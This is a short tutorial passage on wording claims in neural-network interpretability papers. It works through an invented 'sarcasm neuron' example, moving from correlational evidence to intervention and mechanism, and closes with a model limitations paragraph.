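Suppose a draft paper contains the sentence "We identify the sarcasm neuron, which drives sarcasm in the model's replies." The right replacement depends on what the researchers did. All the details and numbers in this example are invented.

Researchers who only recorded activations could write, "Neuron 4112 in layer 18 was more active on sarcastic product reviews than on sincere ones, with an AUROC of 0.84 on reviews we did not use to select it."

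If they also intervened on the neuron, they could add: "Setting this neuron to its average activation on sincere reviews lowered the share of sarcastic replies from 41% to 29% on 400 test prompts. Doing the same to any one of 100 random neurons from that layer changed the share by at most 4 percentage points." This supports the claim that the neuron affects sarcasm, but not that it affects sarcasm specifically, because it might affect jokes or complaints just as much.

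To claim that a neuron has a particular role, researchers would need to show what it does with its inputs. They might write: "This neuron combines a sign of positive wording with a sign of an unwelcome event, as in 'Great, my flight is cancelled.' Removing either sign from its input lowered its activation. Holding three later neurons at their normal activations eliminated its effect on the replies." Even then, calling it "the sarcasm neuron" would be too strong unless they had looked for other neurons with the same role.

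A limitations paragraph for the study that only recorded activations could read as follows:

> We compared 500 sarcastic and 500 sincere English product reviews, matched for product and length. The two sets may still differ in other ways, such as how much they exaggerate. We scored each neuron by the AUROC of its average activation over a review, a measure that can miss neurons that respond to a single word. We fixed a cutoff of 0.80 in advance, and 12 of 348,160 neurons passed it, both in the original reviews and in 400 new ones. When we shuffled the labels and repeated the search 100 times, the highest score was 0.60. Nine of the 12 neurons correlated above 0.7 with a neuron we did not select, and a probe using the next 12 neurons did almost as well as one using ours (AUROC 0.86 and 0.88). We therefore do not claim that the signal is confined to these neurons. We did not change any activations,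 so we do not know whether the model uses these neurons to write sarcastic replies, or whether suppressing them would change how sarcastic its replies are. If the neurons were as active on sincere exaggeration as on sarcasm, we would withdraw the label "sarcasm".
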